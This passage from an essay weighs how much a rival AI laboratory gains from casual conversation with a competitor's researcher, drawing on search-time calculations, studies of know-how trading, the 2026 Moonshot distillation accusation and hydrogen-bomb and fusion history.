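Aschenbrenner compared AI laboratories with quantitative trading firms, which make money by finding patterns in market prices. Several people had told him that they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to destroy their firm's advantage. The comparison makes it plausible that a very valuable secret can be short. But a trading method stops making money when competitors trade on it too, whereas a laboratory can keep using a method that has leaked. Aschenbrenner also pointed out that the trading firms do keep their secrets,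 so people can evidently keep a secret even when it would take only an hour to tell.

His own plan for protecting AI secrets fits poorly with the strong version of this view. He thought that probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of how to carry out a given breakthrough, though more need to know the basic idea. He proposed to vet those dozens and watch them closely, which would protect the details. But if the basic idea is most of the secret, the laboratory also has to worry about the larger group who know it.

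In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations). He was asking the American government to help companies defend themselves against industrial espionage, and he didn't explain where the figure came from.

A secret could be worth $100 million to a company if, for example, it cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run by a tenth. Amodei said in the same interview that the cost of producing a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the industry as a whole cuts costs by a tenth roughly every four weeks, so learning the secret could move a rival ahead by only about a month.

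Other secrets may determine whether a laboratory can do something at all, so their value can't be measured as a cost saving. Aschenbrenner was especially worried about these because he expected developers to run short of useful training data. A laboratory without a method for getting past that shortage would then be unable to build a better model, however many chips it had. Ruth's method for training on day-long jobs might be a secret of this sort, since Pavel's team can't yet train on such jobs at any price.

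Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restated the case in more measured terms in July 2026. They write in their summary that even a glimpse of a screen could reveal some methods. The experts they consulted thought spying through human contacts was highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. They also see a major risk in employees letting things slip in casual conversation or conference talks, which technical controls alone can't address. Their main remedy is to reduce the number of people who know a complete method. At the strictest levels of protection, laboratories would also restrict their researchers' travel and communication.

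Aschenbrenner and Amodei had inside knowledge of the field, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they were also arguing for stronger protection, and neither described a case in which a rival learned a particular secret in conversation and saved a known amount of time.

### How a hint shortens a search

Without such cases, a fuller version of the earlier calculation with eight approaches can at least show what would make a hint valuable. Suppose Pavel's team has twelve ideas for stopping its training runs from collapsing. Exactly one works, all twelve look equally likely, and each takes three weeks to test. If the team tests them one at a time, it needs six and a half tests on average, or 19.5 weeks. If Ruth lets slip something true that leaves only three ideas, the team needs two tests on average, or six weeks, so the hint saves an average of 13.5 weeks.

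The team still has to turn the right idea into a working system. If that takes 30 weeks with or without the hint, the total falls from 49.5 weeks to 36, a saving of a little over a quarter. People who think skill matters most might object that 30 weeks is far too short. If building the system took 300 weeks, the hint would save only about 4 percent of the total. But the rival would still finish 13.5 weeks sooner, which may matter more in a race than the percentage saved.

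Changing the other assumptions makes more difference to the number of weeks saved.

| Assumptions | Average search without the hint | Average search with the hint | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a time, true hint | 19.5 weeks | 6 weeks | 13.5 weeks |
| Four tests at a time, true hint | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| One test at a time, hint wrong one time in five | 19.5 weeks | 9.6 weeks | 9.9 weeks |
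| One test at a time, true hint, but each test of the right idea misses it half the time | 55.5 weeks | 15 weeks | 40.5 weeks |

A team with enough people and chips to test four ideas at once finds the answer in two rounds on average and three at most. The hint cuts this to one round, saving only three weeks. It still saves a lot of work, because the team starts three tests instead of an average of eight.

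An unreliable hint can still be useful. Suppose it is wrong one time in five, and the team tests the three suggested ideas first and then goes back to the other nine. When the hint is wrong, the team spends nine weeks on three failures and then an average of 15 more finding the answer, for a total of 24. Averaged over right and wrong hints, the search takes 9.6 weeks, so the hint still saves 9.9 weeks. The average saving would fall to zero if the hint were wrong three times in four, which is how often three ideas picked at random would miss the answer. This assumes the team gives up on a bad hint after one try at each idea. A team that trusted Ruth completely and kept retrying the three wrong ideas could end up worse off than if she had told it nothing.

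In the last row of the table, a test no longer always identifies the right idea. The groups in Collins's laser study often had the right design and still couldn't make it work. Suppose Pavel's team, for lack of practice, has only a half chance of recognizing the right idea each time it tests it, and starts the list again whenever it reaches the end without success. Without the hint, the search now takes more than a year on average, and the hint saves three times as much time as before. A team that knows the answer is one of three ideas will keep retesting those three, and so get the practice it needs. So when a skill is hard to learn, a hint about where to apply it can be worth more.

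Aschenbrenner's main historical example is a failed test of this kind. In the fall of 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi had measurements suggesting that graphite could be used to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep them secret, and he reluctantly did. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work, and the German project turned to heavy water instead. If Fermi had published, the Germans could have checked their result against his. Aschenbrenner believes that this wrong turn doomed the German bomb. That may give one measurement too much weight, since the German project was also far smaller than the American one. But it is a good example of how a single number could have led a rival to reconsider an approach it had wrongly ruled out.

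The calculation also assumes that all twelve ideas look equally likely to the team. If Pavel's colleagues already favored the three ideas that Ruth's hint leaves, they would have tested those first, and the hint would save them no time. Kidder imagined his study group in roughly this position, having already learned from the published articles where to look.

Bethe was more worried about an idea that isn't on the list. If Pavel's team has never thought of the approach that works, it can spend 36 weeks testing all twelve and find that none works. A hint that adds the missing idea saves the time the team would have needed to think of it, which might be a week, or several years if Bethe was right about why the French took so long.

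## The view that a rival learns the same things anyway

Ruth's employer might accept that a hint can shorten a search and still not mind that she gave Pavel one. He would soon have learned the same things from a new colleague, a paper, a product or someone else's gossip, so she gave away little extra at the dinner. Kidder thought much the same about the hydrogen bomb. The argument is most convincing where competitors already share so much that one more conversation hardly matters, as seems to have been the case in the American steel industry of the 1980s.

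### Steelmakers who helped their competitors

In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel studied minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in an electric furnace instead of starting from ore. About forty American companies ran them. He picked the four largest and six others chosen at random, and interviewed, mostly by telephone, managers who had direct knowledge of the manufacturing process. He asked what know-how their firms had developed, whether they traded it with competitors, and what they held back.

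All ten firms traded know-how. Some trained another company's workers for free, or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Typically, an engineer with a problem called someone he had met at a conference. The person he called refused if the answer seemed vital to his own firm, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to know something worth having later. Nobody kept track of favors, but people who accepted help felt obliged to return it.

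Several interviewees mentioned an eleventh firm, Quanex, that behaved differently, so von Hippel called it too. Quanex allowed no plant visits and said it had nothing to learn from minimills, though some minimills disputed this. It made specialty steels and said secrecy was normal among its actual competitors.

Know-how also spread without these favors. Equipment suppliers visited the plants, noticed modifications and told other customers about them. Buyers toured the plants too, so anything visible on the factory floor was hard to hide.

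Von Hippel argued that any competent firm could have developed most of the know-how the engineers traded, given some time and money. In one of his examples, a company that made waferboard, a wood product similar to plywood, had a machine that kept jamming. It learned from its competitors how to control the moisture in the wood. Without their help, its workers could have kept clearing the machine by hand until one of its own engineers solved the problem. The help saved the company some trouble but probably didn't change its position in the market.

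But a conversation cost one firm in the same study a great deal. The firm, a minimill, had found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. It was generally open, but it kept this method secret for several years. It apparently lost the secret when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department. Evidently, the method hadn't spread through suppliers, customers or visiting engineers during those years.

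These are the managers' own accounts, and although von Hippel could ask other firms who had invented something, he couldn't check who had told whom. In pilot interviews, he found the custom widespread in aerospace but rare or absent among fabricators of powdered metals.

He explained the difference by comparing what know-how earns a firm when a competitor also has it with the extra it earns when the competitor doesn't. Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece earns $10,000 for any firm that uses it, plus $4,000 for its original owner if the other firm never gets it. If both firms share, each has two pieces and earns $20,000. If both keep quiet, each earns $14,000. A firm that takes without giving earns $24,000 and leaves the other with $10,000. That makes cheating tempting, but two firms that expect to deal with each other for years do better by sharing.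 If the extra is $12,000 instead, each firm earns $22,000 by keeping quiet and still only $20,000 by sharing, so the firms stop trading.

How much a rival gains from being told something, rather than working it out on its own, can change from month to month. Aerospace engineers said they shared most know-how freely until an important government contract came up, then stopped, and started again after the award. A competitor could have worked out the same things on its own, but not before the bids were due. Two AI laboratories racing to release the next model may be in the same position as those bidders for most of the year.

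### When a competitor stops answering

Firms that trade favors for years have a reason to be honest, since an engineer who gets bad advice finds out as soon as he tries it. Ruth and Pavel may never meet again, and he can't test what she says until he gets home. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a mathematical model of why someone in her position might tell the truth anyway.

In the model, two competitors take turns. The first has an idea, and can state it honestly, keep it to herself or give a false version. The second can think of an improvement only if he hears the honest version, and even then he might not. If he does, he faces the same choice. The conversation ends when one of them has nothing to add or decides to say nothing. Each then uses the ideas to cut costs.

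Suppose Ruth has an idea that would earn her laboratory $100 if it had no competition for its customers. It competes with Pavel's laboratory for 10 percent of them. Competition forces the laboratories to pass on to those customers any saving that both can make, so Ruth earns money from them only on ideas that Pavel lacks. If she says nothing, the idea earns her an extra $10 from those customers.

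If she tells Pavel her idea, she gives up the $10. But he has an even chance of improving on it, she has an even chance of improving on his version, and so on, with each improvement worth 95 percent as much as the one before. On average the improvements still to come are worth about $90, and her laboratory keeps the nine-tenths that comes from its own customers. That is about $81, more than the $10 she gives up, so she tells him. If the laboratories competed for 60 percent of their customers, silence would be worth $60 and talking only about $36, so she would stop talking.

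In general, the two rivals keep talking honestly as long as *p* × *b* is at least *s*, where *p* is the chance that the listener can improve on an idea, *b* is the value of each improvement as a fraction of the last, and *s* is the share of customers they compete for. In the example, *p* × *b* is 0.475, so Ruth keeps talking honestly as long as the laboratories compete for no more than 47.5 percent of their customers.

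She tells Pavel the truth because he can't build on a false idea. If his next idea didn't depend on hers, each would do better to mislead the other, and neither could believe the other. Since it does depend on hers, lying takes more effort than staying silent and still ends the useful part of the conversation.

Stein then let the second person, Pavel, decide whether to talk to a third. This is a worse trade than Ruth's, because she gave away one idea in the hope of getting one back, while Pavel would have to give away everything he and Ruth had worked out together for the same hope. With the same odds, and a 10 percent overlap between neighbors in the chain, he passes on what they worked out only if it was built from six ideas or fewer.

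The cutoff of seven depends on invented numbers, but the reasoning behind it is a problem for the view that Pavel would have heard everything anyway. Half-formed ideas spread more widely than well-developed ones, which tend to stay with the few people who developed them, so the ideas Pavel was most likely to pick up from general gossip were the ones least worth knowing.

The model also implies that two laboratories selling nearly the same product to the same customers will tell each other nothing. That may be true of their chief executives, but an engineer has her own reasons to talk. Von Hippel suggested that one reason is to look useful to a company that might hire her. Ruth may also have enjoyed talking to somebody who understood the problem.

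### What changed when people stopped meeting

If rivals could learn the same things by other routes, reducing informal talk would have no effect. To test this, economists have looked for cases in which people talked less for reasons outside their control.

Michael Andrews's *Bar Talk* (2021) compares the number of patents in American counties that lost their saloons to a state ban on alcohol with the number in counties that were already dry, where the ban changed little. Workers from different firms in the same trade often met in saloons, some of which had names like "Mechanics' Exchange." Before federal prohibition, states outlawed saloons at different dates, and some counties had already done so themselves. The main comparison uses only counties that had kept the same policy for years and had also voted for it, to avoid places where attitudes were changing.

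After a state ban, the counties that lost their saloons produced 8 to 18 percent fewer patents a year than expected from the counties that were already dry. The drop was largest in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years. Women, who seldom went to saloons, did not patent less. The drop was no larger in states that banned drinking altogether than in states that still allowed it at home, which suggests that the loss of conversation mattered more than the loss of alcohol.

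The recovery partly supports the view. People found other places to talk, but it took them several years, and their new contacts were different. Inventors who had patented before were more likely to work with new partners, and they moved into new kinds of invention. Patents by a single inventor fell about as much as joint ones, so people seem to have lost ideas as well as collaborators.

Still, Andrews counted inventions, which doesn't measure how much competitors learned from one another's secrets. Laborers, machinists and carpenters were among the most common inventors of the time, and a conversation may help a machinist sooner than it helps a laboratory that needs a year and a building full of chips to act on it. The bans may also have affected patenting in other ways. Andrews found no sign that businesses closed or inventors moved away, but the local records for those years are thin.

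A century later, *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022) used smartphone location data to measure meetings in Silicon Valley. Atkin, Chen and Popov identified about 51,500 workers at firms that file patents by finding phones that were in a firm's building for many hours. They counted a meeting whenever workers from two buildings were in the same square, about 150 meters on a side, for at least ten minutes of the same half-hour. They checked whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more often.

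Firms whose workers met more often did cite each other more, but firms also arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, which would produce the same pattern. To isolate chance meetings, Atkin and colleagues looked at the firms' neighbors. If people from the offices next to firm A often end up in the same places as people from the offices next to firm B, even though their industries are unrelated, then the local cafés, roads and apartment buildings probably bring A's and B's workers together by chance too. Using only this variation, and only encounters more than five kilometers from either office, they estimated that a quarter fewer meetings would mean about 8 percent fewer citations.

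Two phones being in the same city block doesn't show that their owners talked. The method also can't show whether meetings led firms to cite more work or only to cite different firms. People in Silicon Valley may also be unusually talkative.

Patents and patent applications become public, so the inventors who cited them could normally have found them without meeting anybody. If chance meetings still made a difference, then public information often failed to reach people who could use it until somebody mentioned it. Bostrom's attention hazard depends on this. However, the study is limited as evidence about secrets, because it measured the spread of knowledge that firms had chosen to publish.

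Both effects are modest. Most inventing and citing went on as before, so people evidently learned a good deal in other ways. But those other ways did not fully make up the difference, except in the case of the saloons, where it took some years.

### What else tells an AI laboratory about its rivals

Pavel's team has ways to learn that the steelmakers didn't, though it can learn the most through an old one, hiring somebody from Ruth's team. A new colleague brings skill as well as hints, knows what failed, and is there every day to answer questions. California, where several of the largest American laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor.

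Trade-secret law still forbids her to take confidential methods with her, and companies do sue. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get its trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A court can order an engineer to return files, but it can't make her forget that cutting up the long jobs was a dead end. The threat of a lawsuit may make her new employer careful about what it asks. Recruiting is also slow, and an engineer in San Francisco is much less likely to join a laboratory in Beijing than one nearby.

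A paper reaches everyone at once, but only when its author chooses. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If a laboratory publishes on that schedule, a researcher who describes the method at dinner gives a rival at most a six-month head start. But some methods are never published, and papers can leave out a lot about the others, as Collins's laser builders found.

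Other companies release the weights of their models, so anybody can run and adapt them. Pavel can study such a model's design and test what it can do, but the weights don't come with a list of what the company tried first or an explanation of how it kept the training from collapsing.

A rival can also learn from a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a laboratory trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In July 2026 the American government accused a Chinese company of secretly distilling an American company's model.

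The company was Moonshot AI, which had presented its Kimi K3 model on July 16. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on several tests, including programming, and trailed only those companies' newest flagship models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between "multiple methods of access to avoid detection."

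Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not replied publicly by July 23. China's government had rejected similar accusations before. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been K3's main source because the two launches were so close together. Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

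One piece of public evidence was that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organization Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers. Distillation would produce this habit, but a model might also pick it up from Claude's answers on the public internet. Anthropic had claimed in February that Moonshot used fake accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If so, Moonshot could have learned a lot from earlier Claude models even if Fable came too late to matter much. But the figure is Anthropic's own, and the accounts of the dispute don't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

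If the accusation is true, Moonshot gained something valuable without talking to anybody at Anthropic. But distillation copies what a model does and doesn't reveal how its developer trained it. Pavel's team could collect thousands of examples of Ruth's model completing day-long jobs and train on those. The resulting model might do such jobs fairly well, but his team still wouldn't know how to keep its own training from collapsing, which it would need to know to go beyond her model. His team would also have to wait until her laboratory put the model on sale, while Ruth can talk about a method her team is still developing.

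| Route | What the rival gets | What it often lacks | When the rival can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Skill, research direction and negative knowledge | Work the new employee took no part in | After months of recruiting |
| Papers | Ideas and results the author chose to publish | Failures and practical detail | When the author publishes, if ever |
| Open weights | A working model and its design | Training data and methods | On release |
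| Distillation | Many examples of what the model does | The training method | Once the rival can reach the product |
| Conversation | Hints, failures and rough magnitudes | Most practical skill | At any time |

The table suggests that a conversation adds most early on and when it covers abandoned work. Pavel is unlikely to learn from a paper or a product what Ruth's team abandoned in the spring, and her laboratory may not have a product for him to study yet. Once it does, and someone has left her team for his, she can tell him much less that he couldn't learn elsewhere.

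### How long secrecy protects a lead

Nobody has measured how long an average secret takes to get from one AI laboratory to another. The closest substitute is the lag between closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and open-weight models. Researchers measure it as the time from when a closed model first reaches a certain level on tests to when an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has published several estimates since 2024, ranging from about three months to about a year depending on the period and the measure used.

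This suggests that secrecy usually protects a lead for months rather than many years. But the lag is a poor guide to how long any one secret lasts, because it has many causes. A developer of open-weight models may be behind because it has fewer chips or less money, even if it knows every method the leader uses. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new users within days of launching K3 because it was short of computing power. A developer could also close the gap by distillation, without learning any of the leader's methods.

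Release dates add a further error, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the methods used to build it are older still. A developer can also tune a model to do well on the tests. Methods differ widely in how long they stay valuable, which an average doesn't show.

The lag also reflects how much researchers already talk. If they gossip at parties and change jobs freely, a lead that now lasts three months might last longer without the gossip. So a short lag doesn't show that conversation is harmless.

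### The most that a conversation can save

If a single hint would have reached the rival *d* weeks later by another route, the conversation saves the rival at most *d* weeks. Without the dinner, Pavel's team could still do everything it would have done after it, only *d* weeks later, so it would finish at most *d* weeks later.

A team that misses a hint will usually lose less time than it takes to hear the hint elsewhere, because it keeps working in the meantime. In the earlier example, a team had twelve ideas to test at three weeks each, and a hint at dinner that narrowed them to three saved an average of 13.5 weeks. That figure assumes the team would never have heard the hint from anyone else. If it would have, the dinner saved less time.

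| When the same hint would have arrived anyway | Average time the dinner saves |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks later | 2.3 weeks |
| 6 weeks later | 4.3 weeks |
| 12 weeks later | 7.8 weeks |
| 24 weeks later | 12.3 weeks |
| Never | 13.5 weeks |

During a six-week wait, for example, the team can test two ideas. It may find the right one, or eliminate a wrong one that the hint would not have ruled out, so it loses 4.3 weeks on average instead of six.

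The limit holds only if a team would get the same hint another way while it could still use it. A paper that describes the method but omits the dead ends gives a smaller hint. A team that has been failing for a year may lose its budget before the news arrives, so even a short delay could end the project. The limit also doesn't measure how much a week matters. For aerospace firms preparing a bid, a few weeks could decide who gets the contract.

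People who say that a rival will learn something anyway also tend to speak as if they knew *d*. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Pavel's team would have heard the hint six weeks later, and a 20% chance that it never would have. The dinner then saves the team about six weeks on average, compared with 4.3 if it had been certain to hear the hint six weeks later. Nearly half of the average saving comes from the 20% chance that the team would never have heard the hint. If Stein's model is right about which ideas spread, that chance is highest for the most valuable ones.

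The answer also depends on whether an engineer or her employer is deciding. Suppose ten people on Ruth's team know about the dead end, and all ten talk freely at conferences. Any one of them can reasonably think that her silence would change little, since Pavel would hear about it from one of the other nine within weeks. Their employer can't reason that way about all ten, because a rule that kept the whole team quiet would remove most of the other ways Pavel could hear about it, as well as the dinner. Such a rule might therefore protect the secret for much longer than one engineer's silence could.

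## How much time hints saved in weapons and fusion programs

The calculations about Ruth and Pavel used invented numbers. The history of nuclear weapons and fusion research offers a rough check, because in a few cases the record shows when a group learned something from outside and when it got a result. Participants and historians mostly agree on those dates but disagree about how long the group would have needed without the hint.

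### Eight days at Farm Hall

On the evening of August 6, 1945, ten German scientists heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. Most of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. British intelligence was holding them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and had hidden microphones in the rooms. The BBC told them how powerful the bomb was, how much it had cost to develop and how many people had worked on it, but very little about how it worked.

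Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, at first refused to believe the news. Later that night he gave Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, an estimate of how much uranium such a bomb would need, and it was far too high. On August 14 he gave the others a lecture on how the bomb must work, with a new estimate that was roughly right.

The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited the transcripts, concluded that Heisenberg had never done the calculation properly before. If so, knowing that a bomb had worked and reading a few newspaper reports led him to do in eight days what he hadn't done in six years of work on fission. The journalist Thomas Powers argued instead that Heisenberg had understood the bomb during the war and kept it to himself. On the first night, Hahn reminded Heisenberg that he used to give a much smaller figure, which gives Powers some support.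 A German army report from early 1942 had also given a range that included a reasonable answer. If Powers is right, the news saved Heisenberg very little time, because he already knew most of it.

Even if Bernstein is right, the eight days cover only a calculation, since nobody at Farm Hall had to obtain uranium or build anything. The episode shows how quickly a prepared person can work out a theory once he is sure there is something to find. But he has to believe the news first, which took Heisenberg several hours and might have taken longer if he had heard it from a competitor in conversation.

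### The American test and the Soviet bomb

On November 1, 1952, the United States tested the first device built on the central idea of the hydrogen bomb, the one Bethe and Kidder later argued about. The Soviet Union first tested a corresponding design on November 22, 1955, so *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the gap at three years. People often put it at only about ten months because the Soviets exploded a different kind of hydrogen bomb in August 1953.

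The American test showed Soviet scientists that an H-bomb was possible. It also scattered radioactive debris around the world, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argued in *The H-Bomb* that this debris may have given away the secret. They relied heavily on interviews with Bethe, who told them that a competent group could have found the "key to the whole business" in the debris. He also thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to interpret the debris and then design and build a bomb.

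Some American advisers had worried about this at the time. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, thought the Soviets would learn a lot from the test. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime military research, urged the secretary of state to postpone it. Bush had headed the panel that reviewed the evidence from the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, and later testified that the evidence had revealed a good deal about the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it.

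So the Soviets could plausibly have learned from the American debris, but this doesn't show that they did. Bethe said he couldn't prove it, and Hirsch and Mathews wrote that they didn't know whether the Soviets had used the information. In *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991), De Geer doubted that the evidence they described would have been enough by itself. He suggested a further clue that would have made the answer easier to find, but his data for it came from a 1976 Chinese test.

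A Russian physics journal translated the article by Hirsch and Mathews in 1991, and its editors hoped that Soviet weapons designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) did so in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Khariton had been the scientific head of the main Soviet weapons laboratory from 1946 to 1992, so he was in a position to know, but he also had a personal stake in the answer. He and Smirnov had already disputed Western claims about the hydrogen bomb in a lecture described in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soviet scientists speak out*.

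The Soviet designers maintained that they had learned nothing useful from the debris, though some of them had tried. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist most closely associated with the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the American test, hoping to find traces of it. A chemist absentmindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

Documents from the Soviet archives mostly support the designers. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that the central idea first appears in these documents in a short memo that Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich wrote in January 1954. That was fourteen months after the American test and twenty-two months before the Soviets tested a bomb based on it. The memo's title and sketch suggest that the idea grew out of the bomb the Soviets had tested in 1953. Even after they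 had their own version, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. They would presumably have been surer if they had found the principle in American debris.

Wellerstein and Geist also argue that if Soviet intelligence could have claimed credit for the bomb, it would have done so to discredit Sakharov, who had become a dissident. This is a good argument against a hidden spy, but it hardly applies to scientists collecting snow. Wellerstein and Geist's documents also can't rule out the simplest hint, the size of the American explosion. Anyone who learned how large it was would have known there was a better way to make a hydrogen bomb.

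Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, thought it very probable that the Soviets would have taken much longer if the United States hadn't tested first. He may be right, but the Soviet designers soon had another reason to look for a new approach. They had expected to develop their 1953 bomb into a much larger one, and by the middle of 1954 they could see that this would be difficult and expensive. If the American test led them to the idea in January, it may have saved them only the months before these difficulties forced them to look for it. But they might also have started looking that summer and taken years to find it.

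Britain is a stronger example of learning from debris, if Bethe remembered correctly. He said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from US-supplied samples of debris from the 1955 Soviet test. Britain first successfully tested a bomb of this kind in November 1957, two years after the Soviet test. But Bethe was repeating what others had told him almost thirty years earlier, and Britain had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before the debris arrived.

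### Six years with the right document

Soviet intelligence had also obtained a much fuller hint, years before the American test. In May 1946 Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a patent application that contained an early version of part of the central idea. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, a letter to Physics Today, De Geer (2018) recalled a talk by Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, at a conference in Russia in 1996. Barkovsky said he had collected documents from Fuchs in London on March 13, 1948, and showed the audience sketches from the patent.

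Nearly six years then passed before Sakharov and Zel'dovich wrote their memo. Wellerstein and Geist agree that Fuchs described this work to the Soviets in detail, but conclude that the spies' information about hydrogen bombs was of limited value. On either account, the document did not quickly lead Soviet scientists to the answer.

Secrecy may explain some of the delay. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, writes that very few people in the Soviet Union knew what intelligence about the hydrogen bomb had arrived in 1945. If officials handled the 1948 documents the same way, the people most able to use them may not have seen them.

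But the Americans had the same material and were also slow. The patent came from their own laboratory. Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but he didn't reach the full idea until early 1951, after a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Goncharov attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of the physics, which scientists had to learn to calculate before they could see the value of Fuchs's proposal. De Geer thinks Teller and Sakharov were each too attached to an earlier design of their own.

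Fuchs also passed on information about Teller's earlier design, which did not work. Bethe wrote in 1952 that if the Soviets had followed it, they would have "wasted a lot of effort on a project without military significance." They did work on a version of it, alongside their own designs. According to the American Institute of Physics (1996), they found the successful idea only after it became clear that there was no point in continuing with it. Fuchs had therefore given them one hint in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, and in 1948 nobody in either country knew which was which.

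A hint may even have gone from the Soviet program to the American one. Arnold Kramish, who worked with the CIA on estimates of Soviet nuclear progress, told De Geer that he had given Ulam a report on Soviet fusion experiments shortly before the breakthrough. The report came from an Austrian physicist whom the Soviets had forced to work for them. Kramish was convinced that it had given Ulam his idea, but this is only his belief about Ulam's thinking. Hirsch and Mathews, like Goncharov, trace the idea to Ulam's own work on improving atomic bombs.

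The fastest Soviet response on record followed an announcement that contained no technical information. On January 31, 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov (1996) reports in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that within four days the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic project discussed a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and that the government formally ordered work on one on February 26. The Americans did not yet know how to build one, so Truman had revealed only their goal. That apparently helped speed up the Soviet decision to commit people and money, though Soviet scientists had been studying the problem since 1945.

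### A lecture tour in 1976

Leonid Rudakov, the Soviet physicist whose openness Kidder had cited, toured American fusion laboratories in the summer of 1976 and spoke freely about the idea that Bethe later wanted to keep secret. According to a report in *Science* that Kidder quotes in the letters Morland published, officials in Washington telephoned each laboratory after Rudakov left and urged the staff to keep his talk quiet and stay noncommittal about its importance. Scientists joked that the work was classified at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, but declassified in Russia.

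Some of Rudakov's listeners in the United States already knew the idea, so they learned mainly that the Soviets were willing to discuss it. Other listeners could learn more. He had also spoken at an international conference, a Soviet journal published his group's work that August, and a trade magazine described it in September. The 1977 annual report of a laser laboratory in Osaka cited his paper, and Kidder thought the report showed that the Japanese fully understood the principle, including the mathematics.

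In the fall of 1977 Kidder visited a laboratory at Garching, near Munich, where he sat on an advisory council. Richard Sigel, the deputy head of its laser fusion program, explained the idea and its advantages to him. Sigel said he knew the Americans classified it, and asked whether his group should concentrate on it, avoid it or do something else. Kidder answered that he couldn't comment.

Two foreign groups seemed to have learned a secret idea about a year after Rudakov's tour. The Osaka group cited his work, so it clearly knew of it, but the evidence for Garching is weaker. Kidder wrote only that Garching's knowledge "probably" came from Rudakov. Livermore's classification officer, who reported the conversation to Washington, mentioned anecdotes from "the past few years" about uncleared scientists who knew the idea, and some of these may have predated the tour. The Germans could also have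 found the idea on their own, since fusion researchers were working on closely related physics.

Knowing which approach the Americans considered important enough to keep secret could be very useful to a fusion program. Sigel was asking Kidder how to divide his group's work, and an answer might have saved him more time than another explanation of the physics.

The order of two results doesn't by itself show that the second group learned from the first. Rudakov's group reported in 1976 that it had produced signs of fusion by firing electron beams at small targets, and Sandia reported a similar result in 1977. But in Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron-beam fusion* (1977), the head of Sandia's program said he believed his group was the first to use a principle that allowed a less powerful beam.

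Rudakov told the truth about his own work, but his openness also encouraged some Americans to draw a wrong conclusion about Soviet beam weapons. Robinson (1977), in *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, listed Rudakov's revelations among the recent events that had persuaded some analysts that the Soviet Union was close to testing a particle-beam weapon that would destroy missiles. Their other evidence included a mysterious test site in Kazakhstan. The CIA doubted their interpretation, and after the Cold War the site turned out to have been for testing nuclear rocket engines.

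### The idea France already had

Bethe used France as an example of how long able scientists can miss the central idea. He dated its first atomic test to 1958 instead of 1960, but even counting from 1960, France took longer than the other four early nuclear powers to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

| Country | First atomic test | First test of a hydrogen bomb of this kind | Interval |
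|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

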